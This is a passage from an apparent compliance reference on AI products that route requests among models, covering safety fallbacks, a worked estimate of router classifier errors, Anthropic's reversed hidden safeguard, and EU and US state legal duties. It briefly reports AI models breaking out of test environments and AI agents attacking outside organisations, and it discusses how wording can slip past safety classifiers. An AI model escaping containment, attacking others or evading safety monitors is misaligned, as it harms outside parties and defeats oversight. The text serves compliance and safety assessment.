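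A fallback does not show that the requested model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and added Fable 5's new biology classifiers anyway. Anthropic also found that its threshold for automated research did not apply to Mythos 5, but it restricted help with frontier AI development because it worried about speeding up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

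These findings apply equally to Fable 5, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5. But Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards for a small number of vetted Mythos 5 partners, so the inventory needs one field for the developer's finding about the model and another for the safeguards in the product.

### Two rules for a mixed product

When only some reachable models cross a threshold, a company can adopt a product-wide rule and give every request the strictest safeguards that any reachable model requires. It can instead adopt a model-by-model rule, where each model keeps its own safeguards and the company relies on the router to separate the traffic.

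Compliance with the product-wide rule is easier to prove because an investigator can establish which safeguards applied without first establishing which model answered. A routing mistake also cannot take a request outside those safeguards. However, people whose questions would have gone to a harmless model anyway face more delay and more false alarms. Adding one model to the pool can also change the safeguards for all traffic, so a company that uses Microsoft Foundry's default pool would have to review its safeguards whenever Microsoft added a model.

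A product company often cannot apply this rule in full, because it does not control every safeguard. Refusal training is built into a model's weights, and OpenAI runs its own monitor and bans accounts itself. A company that also offers models from DeepSeek or Meta cannot extend OpenAI's monitor to them. It can approximate the rule by applying its own content filters, identity checks and topic limits across the product.

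The model-by-model rule keeps the burden of safeguards more proportionate to the risk, and more people get a useful answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage in which Anthropic defends its fallbacks on this ground, saying that a reply from Opus 4.8 is a much better experience than a refusal from Fable. But the rule also makes the router a safeguard. If the router sends a dangerous request to the wrong model, the protection has failed, just as it fails when a content filter misses something.

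A router can serve as a safety measure only if it is built to recognise dangerous requests. Foundry's router chooses models by expected quality and cost, so a company that uses it cannot count its choices as a safety measure. GPT-5's router, which sorted questions by difficulty, may even have sent more of the dangerous ones to the stronger model, because detailed technical requests tend to be difficult.

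OpenAI and Anthropic both mix the two rules. OpenAI applied its biology safeguards to both the model it had singled out and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but did not document applying them to gpt-5-main. Anthropic runs a standard set of chemical and biological weapons classifiers on all its recent frontier models and adds stricter ones to Fable 5. A product company can choose a rule for each type of risk. The product-wide rule is safer where a single miss could be catastrophic or where the company has not measured its router's errors.

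### Counting the router's errors

A hypothetical product has a stronger model above a safety threshold and a weaker one below it. A classifier sends requests it considers dangerous to the weaker model and the rest to the stronger one. Of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless requests.

For *N* requests, with a dangerous share *p*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the two kinds of error are:

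Dangerous requests that stay with the stronger model = *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*) = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

Harmless requests sent to the weaker model = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* = 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

The classifier diverts 20,930 requests, of which 950, or about 4.5%, are dangerous. For every dangerous request it diverts, about 21 harmless ones get a weaker answer. This happens even with a low false-alarm rate, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

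Dangerous requests are about 45 times more common in the diverted traffic than in the product's traffic as a whole, so the company has to test the weaker model on the requests that the classifier diverts.

The stronger model may still refuse some of the 50 requests that the classifier missed. But even if it refuses 90% of dangerous requests overall, more than five of the 50 may get through, because wording that gets past the classifier may also get past the model. To estimate how many will, the company has to measure how often the model refuses requests that the classifier missed.

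Recall also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's cyber monitor had a recall of 77.8% on hard prompts. At that rate, the classifier would leave 222 dangerous requests with the stronger model. A company can usually raise recall by making the classifier more cautious, but this also causes more false alarms. If a stricter setting caught 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, it would miss ten dangerous requests and divert 49,950 harmless ones. The better setting depends on how much harm one missed request could do.

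The developers' published figures do not allow the same calculation for a real product. In the passage that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Fewer than 5% therefore had at least one, but a session can contain many requests, and the figure does not separate correct flags from false alarms. In September 2026, in connection with its billing rules, Anthropic said that its false-alarm rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, which implies that the rate for cybersecurity was higher.

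A company that relies on a router as a safeguard should put five things in its safety assessment:

1. The router's recall for each type of risk, with the test prompts, the date and the classifier's version.
2. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.
3. The hosts, apps and account types where it runs.
4. What the product does if the classifier fails or the fallback model is unavailable. A product that serves unchecked requests during an outage has no such safeguard until the outage ends.
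5. The fallback model's own threshold findings, and its rate of harmful answers on diverted requests.

A new classifier or fallback model requires a new assessment, even if the stronger model stays the same. The company may not control either one. If it uses Anthropic's fallbacks, it needs to keep a dated copy of Anthropic's rules and run its own tests of the result.

### The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

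Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give less effective help with some requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, these would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model (quoted in Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*). Anthropic would instead use methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

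The serving model stayed the same, so that was not a silent substitution as this reference uses the term. A log naming Fable 5 would have been correct, but readers could not have learned from it that the answer was weakened unless it also recorded the safeguards applied.

Criticism came quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Some critics feared that hidden limits would spoil academic tests, since researchers could not tell whether a poor score reflected the model's ability or an intervention. Others argued that the practice made any Anthropic release hard to trust.

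Anthropic reversed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June. It told WIRED that it was making the safeguards for frontier AI development visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The changelog in Anthropic's revised card, dated 11 June, confirms that a fallback to an Opus model replaced the original safeguard.

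Press accounts disagree about whether Anthropic had also hidden its cyber and biology switches. According to the headline of *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), users would now learn when Anthropic rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns, which suggests that it had concealed such decisions before. The website Noqta described two false alarms as silent fallbacks, one of them set off by an immunologist's use of the word "cancer". AI Central's *Grounded* lists distillation among the visible categories and then in the hidden one.

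The original card contradicts these accounts. It contrasted the hidden safeguard with those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic's apology and changelog mention a change only to the safeguard for AI development. Reports from the time agree with the card. Fortune wrote on 10 June that the cyber and biology limits redirected users with a visible notification. Understanding AI's writer saw Fable 5 downgrade the question "What is protein?" the same day. Interconnects, which was highly critical of the hidden limits, wrote that the cyber and biology filters explicitly told users when they triggered. Anthropic therefore designed only the AI-development safeguard to be hidden. This evidence doesn't rule out that a particular app failed to display a notice it should have.

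On 12 June, soon after the new arrangement began, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to AI Central, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. API calls to them then returned errors that pointed users to Opus 4.8. An Opus 4.8 answer from that week could therefore have come from a safety fallback or from a customer retrying with that model after the shutdown. An answer about AI development labelled Fable 5 on 9 or 10 June could have come from the deliberately weakened system.

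## Working out who owes which duty under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. A routed product is a system that contains several models, often from different companies, so more than one organisation can owe duties for a single answer. Most duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. A company that uses a system in its work is a "deployer". Both definitions are in Article 3, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces verbatim. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties if they place a model or system on the EU market.

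The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's rules on these models. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission states in an FAQ that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's articles and deadlines in July 2026. Copies of the Act from before then are unreliable on Article 25 and the timetable for high-risk systems.

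Whoever classifies a routed product goes through its inventory one model at a time and then considers the router.

### Which models are general-purpose, and which have systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate either text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A model above that threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one trained with less computation may be general enough.

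The most capable models form a further class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not belong in the class, but the additional duties apply until the Commission agrees.

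Engineers often estimate training compute *C* from the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable values in the network) and the number of training tokens *D* (fragments of words):

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Suppose a router chooses between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 400 billion, and the developer trained both on 15 trillion tokens.

Small model: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

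Large model: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both are general-purpose models, but the Act presumes systemic risk only for the large one. The formula can understate the total for a small model. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, and developers often train small models on text generated by larger ones.

Few product companies can do this calculation, because developers rarely publish the inputs. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a model's status is still unclear from the list, the company should ask the developer and record the reply with its date. It should not rely on the developer's safety framework instead, because the Act uses a different test. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology under its framework and did not say the same of gpt-5-main,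 but both models could have systemic risk under the Act.

The inventory may also have separate entries for versions that the Commission would count as one model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes later training by the same developer. The August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant could therefore be a single model under EU law, though they still need separate entries in the inventory.

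### Who is the provider of each model

A model's provider is usually its developer. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or its own app. The app counts because, under *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu), a model is also placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and offers that system. The duties for models then apply alongside those for systems.

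A developer therefore cannot avoid the duties by leaving a model out of the menu users choose from. If the label gpt-5-chat-safety referred to a distinct general-purpose model, OpenAI was its provider even though no user could select it.

A product company that offers another developer's model under its own brand becomes the provider of the system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations can apply at both levels.

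Under an exception in the guidelines, the Commission treats a company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU after the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. This matters for models with freely downloadable weights. A product company should read the licence of every such model in its pool, because missing an exclusion could leave it with all the duties of a model provider for a model it did not train and cannot document.

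Cloud companies that host other developers' models are harder to classify. The Act defines a "distributor" as someone in the supply chain who makes an AI *system* available, and its definition of "importer" also mentions only systems, so neither term covers a company that merely passes on a model.

### When fine-tuning makes the product company a provider

Many product companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Under the guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

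For the 8-billion-parameter model, the limit is a third of 7.2 × 10²³, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the limit. The developer therefore remains the provider after ordinary fine-tuning. System prompts, content filters and document search don't train the model, so they don't count towards the limit.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

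The test measures the compute used to modify a model, so a company can weaken a model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning and still not become the model's provider. The company would remain responsible for its system, but the developer's evaluations would no longer describe the model that users get. The inventory should record every fine-tuned version separately, however little compute it took.

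### The legal status of the router

The Act has no category for routers, and the Commission's FAQ on its guidelines does not mention them. The Act's definitions make clear who owes which duty in some cases but not in others.

A trained router that only chooses among models is almost certainly not a general-purpose AI model, because it performs one narrow task and writes nothing for the user. But some routers are ordinary language models instructed to pick a model. Such a router is a general-purpose model even if the product uses it only for routing, and its own provider has duties for it.

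A trained router may be an AI system under the Act. The definition covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a router infers from a prompt which model should answer. A fixed rule that moves users to a mini model after 160 messages probably falls outside the definition, since Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

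Neither the Act nor the FAQ settles whether a trained router is a system of its own or a component of a larger one, but the answer probably depends on how its operator supplies it. ChatGPT's router has never been available separately, so it is best seen as a component. Microsoft sells Foundry's router as something a company can deploy by itself, which makes it easier to argue that Microsoft is the provider of an AI system.

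The finished product is easier to classify. A routed chatbot is a general-purpose AI system under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 100 Further cases of AI models with a general-purpose*, which applies that term to any system that can serve a variety of purposes because it contains a general-purpose model.

A developer might instead argue that the router and the models together form one model, since the Act defines a model by what it can do and does not mention how many networks it contains. Mixture-of-experts models, in which an internal router activates different parts of a network for each token, already count as single models. Counting separate models as one could put them above the threshold for systemic risk. For example, two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are below the threshold, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above it.

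The models behind a router are better read as separate models. Developers called gpt-5-thinking through OpenAI's API without using the router, whereas the parts of a mixture-of-experts network are trained together and cannot answer alone. Recital 97 also distinguishes models from the components that turn them into systems. On this reading, adding a router does not remove or merge any duties attached to the models behind it. It may make those duties more work, because providers of systemic-risk models must consider how people use their models, and a router affects which requests each model receives.

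### The duties and the people they protect

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists four duties for providers of any general-purpose model. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a genuinely free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they have systemic risk. A product company that adds a small open model to its pool may therefore receive no documentation beyond what the developer chooses to publish.

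Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Finally, it must maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

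Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market or substantially modifies one. It also becomes the provider if it takes a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, and gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that turned a routed chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would therefore become the provider of that tool.

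The Digital Omnibus spelled out that the original provider then owes the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company planning a high-risk use should look for that statement in the terms of every product it builds on. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components, who would include a router operator.

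Article 50 protects the people who use a system or see its output. The table shows which provisions, if any, require someone to identify the serving model.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Does it require naming the serving model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Model provider | Documentation for the authorities on request | No, it describes the model in general |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider | Information for companies that integrate the model | No, it describes the model in general |
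| Article 55(1) | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Evaluation and risk mitigation | No |
| Article 25(4) | High-risk system provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on information and access | Only if the system provider needs it to comply |
| Article 50(1) | System provider | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | No |
| Article 50(2) | System provider | A machine-readable mark showing that AI generated the content | No |

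None of these provisions expressly entitles a user to know which model wrote an answer. A product could switch models without telling the user and still comply fully with Article 50, because the user would know that the answer came from AI.

A business customer that builds its own system has a better argument. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's developer to give that customer information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A safeguard that sends certain requests to a weaker model is arguably a limitation, and so is one that secretly weakens the answer, as Anthropic's original safeguard for AI development in Fable 5 did. On that view, the developer has to explain that switching can happen and under what conditions, but does not have to report each switch.

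Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring a router operator to disclose which model produced each answer. The provider of a high-risk system has to monitor it and explain its failures, which is hard to do without that information. A court could therefore conclude that the written agreement required by Article 25(4) must oblige the router operator to name the model. Until the high-risk rules apply, a business customer that wants this information should make disclosure a term of its contract.

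The Act also leaves EU consumer law in force. A company that sells access to a named model but supplies a different one may breach consumer law even if it complies with the AI Act.

### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Model providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

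Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives a Model Report for each systemic-risk model it places on the market to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules on models. The report describes the model's capabilities, expected uses and safeguards, the risks the signatory found, and its reasons for releasing the model. It also covers the versions of the model on offer and how their safeguards differ. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, the provider would have to explain there why vetted partners get a version with fewer restrictions.

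The Code is about models, but under the Code signatories should also consider the systems and software that may foreseeably incorporate those models. One report may cover several models if the safeguards for one can't be understood without reference to another model. Fable 5 is a good candidate for such a report because some of its safeguards pass requests to an Opus model.

A signatory must update the report when it has grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example in the Code is a material change in how the model is integrated into systems. If the signatory plans the change itself, it must finish the update before the change goes live. Anthropic's move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback for biology could require an update, because the choice of fallback model is part of the safeguard. OpenAI's decision in October 2025 to send messages showing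 acute distress to a different model probably would not, because the Code focuses on large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Product companies will rarely see these reports, because signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code's transparency chapter is more useful to them. Its documentation form lists the public versions of a model that it covers, which helps companies match a name in the inventory to the right documentation. Signatories also commit to answering downstream companies' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

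### Three routed products

OpenAI routes among its own models in ChatGPT. It is the provider of both the app and the models, so it has all the model duties and the system duties under Article 50. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. One authority can therefore examine the models, the router and the app together.

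An employer that buys ChatGPT for its staff is normally a deployer. It does not build its own system, so Article 53(1)(b) gives it no right to the developer's documentation. The Plus subscriber who asked for GPT-4o and got GPT-5 had no such right either, and Article 50 did not yet apply in September 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o before 2 August 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to meet the model duties for GPT-4o. It released GPT-5 a few days after the cut-off. If GPT-5 counts as a new model, the duties applied from its launch.

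Suppose a company sells a writing assistant under its own name and routes requests among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each developer owes the duties for its own model, and the company is the provider of the assistant. A national authority supervises the assistant, and the AI Office supervises the models.

The product company has to meet Article 50 whichever model answers. If it relies on the developers to mark text as AI-generated and only two of the three do so, answers from the third will break the rule. A failover to the third developer could then make the product non-compliant. It is safer to apply the mark after routing, at a point that every answer passes through.

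It becomes unclear which authority supervises the system if the company replaces one of the three models with its own. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive competence where the same provider developed "the model and the system", but does not address a system with several models from different sources. On a literal reading, the competent authority could depend on which model answered. The company should expect questions from both authorities and keep records of which model produced each answer.

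A company that builds an assistant on Microsoft Foundry's router with default settings is the provider of that assistant. The developers of the models in the router's pool are the providers of those models, and Microsoft may be the provider of the router. The model list updates automatically, so when Microsoft adds a model from a new developer, that developer also has duties towards the company, even though the company didn't choose the model.

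Article 53(1)(b) fits this arrangement badly because it protects companies that "intend to integrate" a model, and it is hard to say that a product company intends to integrate a model it has not heard of. The company could argue that choosing an open-ended pool shows an intention to integrate whatever the pool contains, while a developer could reply that Microsoft was the integrator. The Act does not settle this, nor does it settle whether the product company or Microsoft would inherit the model duties if a developer had excluded the EU from its licence. Restricting the router to a named subset avoids most of the problem, because the company can ask for each model's documentation before adding it.

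A high-risk assistant already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply remains exempt until its design changes significantly. A new model in the pool might be such a change, so an update by Microsoft could end the exemption without the company noticing. If the assistant has gone through the Act's formal assessment, a change to the pool counts as a substantial modification when it affects compliance and was not planned for in the assessment. A company with a high-risk assistant should describe in advance which models may join the pool and what tests they must pass.

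### Enforcement in December 2026

The Act's dates matter more for routed products than for most, because one product can contain models with different deadlines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model duties for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce the model duties; Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
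| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including Article 25 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company building a high-risk product therefore cannot yet rely on the documentation and access that Article 25 will require.

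Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover and order a company to retain data, which could include routing logs.

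*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after AI agents from OpenAI had attacked outside organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. If it recalled one model in a routed product, the router would presumably send that model's traffic to the others, so the company would need to know beforehand whether they could handle it safely.

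The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, which is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

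In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. Punto Informatico described this as the start of an investigation, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only" sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Newsit, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

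Those proceedings would test whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers believe it does not. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. None of the enforcement action reported so far concerns routers or disclosing which model served a request, so companies have no decision to guide them on either.

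## Working out which US state laws on frontier AI apply

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, which all three states call "frontier models". The duties fall on the companies that train those models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the other two states, so a company can usually use the same questions to work out whether each law applies to it.

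California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It is Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Descriptions from 2025 are unreliable because the original act also had a cost test, which covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

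### Which models and developers are covered

Under all three acts, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model in the EU example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is therefore below it. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens is above it:

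6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The total includes the compute used for any fine-tuning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The total for a mini model made by modifying a large one therefore includes the large model's compute. The acts do not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts, so a small model trained from scratch on a large model's output may fall below the US threshold.

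A company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

The acts focus on catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A hurtful reply about a photograph, like the one the ChatGPT Plus subscriber might have feared, falls far outside this definition.

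### What each law requires

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough, so the document may already be in the inventory.

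Other duties apply to the company. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework explains how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to deploy a model. All three acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require developers to report critical safety incidents.

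| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers; start date unclear |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Large frontier developers, every two years | Large frontier developers, every year from 1 January 2027 |
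| Independent audit | None | None | Large frontier developers, every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The New York and Illinois entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The disclosure statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. Large frontier developers in both states also share the cost of administering the law.

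The start date of the Illinois transparency report is uncertain because the clause that requires it has no date of its own. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives the start as 2028. This reading has some support because the risk summaries must describe assessments made under the framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. But the basic report does not depend on a framework, and under the plain text it is due from 1 January 2027. A developer should plan for the earlier date. It will already have most of the content for California, although Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form.

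The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the framework and transparency duties, and must have access to all the material reasonably needed to do so. If a developer's framework relies on a fallback as a safeguard, the auditor would have good reason to ask for evidence that the fallback worked. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

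In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large frontier developers face them. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report breaks the law but is not liable for these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. California does not expressly rule them out, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

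### Whether a routing change is a new deployment

The three acts do not mention routers. They define "deploy" as letting an outside party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Whether a routing change requires a new transparency report depends on that definition and on the phrase "substantially modified", which none of the acts defines.

Adding a model to a router's list is a new deployment if outsiders could not use that model before. If OpenAI let ChatGPT's router select a new frontier model that did not appear in the menu, OpenAI would still have made the model available and would owe a report by that day. If Microsoft adds a model to Foundry that OpenAI already offers through its API, OpenAI does not owe another report because the model is not new.

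A developer that sends a small share of live traffic to an unreleased model might argue that it has not deployed the model. Making a model available is not deployment if the primary purpose is development or evaluation, or, in Illinois, research. This exception clearly covers access for outside testers. It fits ordinary users less well, because they come to the product for an answer and may not know they are part of a test. The argument weakens as the test runs longer and includes more users.

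Changing the routing rule changes which requests a model receives but not its weights, so it probably does not modify the model. As under the EU AI Act, someone could argue that the router and its models together form one model, and that a significant change to the router therefore modifies that model. California and New York give this argument some support by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system". Illinois does not define the term. The narrower reading, that the router is not part of the model, is more convincing because the definition of "deploy" treats other software as something combined with a model rather than part of it.

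Changing the fallback target doesn't alter the requested model's weights either, but it may alter a safeguard that the developer has described in public. Anthropic did this when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback for biology. The person checking such a change should look at three things:

1. The developer's test for a substantial modification. The acts require each large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer whose test includes changes to safeguards may owe a report where another developer would not.
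2. The framework's description of the fallback. If the change amounts to a material modification of the framework, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
3. The developer's other public statements. The acts do not expressly require it to update an old transparency report, but repeating a description of a safeguard that no longer exists could be misleading. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

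Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so there may be no written test for what counts as a substantial modification. Retraining a model is more likely to count as one than any of these routing changes, even if the model keeps its name.

### Companies that only route

A product company or gateway that has never trained or started to train a frontier model is not a frontier developer, however large its revenue and even if it routes requests to frontier models. The main duties of all three acts therefore do not apply to it.

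Ordinary fine-tuning should not make a company a frontier developer. California and New York apply that term only to those who have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose compute counts, but it also refers to training a model with that much compute, which a company does not do in a small fine-tuning run.

A less clear clause in the New York and Illinois acts allows a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. A gateway is probably not liable under this clause, because the same section requires that statement only from large frontier developers. Some doubt remains because neither act defines "large frontier model", and a gateway arguably deploys the models it offers. New York's regulator, an office in the Department of Financial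 Services, could use its power to make rules to remove the doubt.

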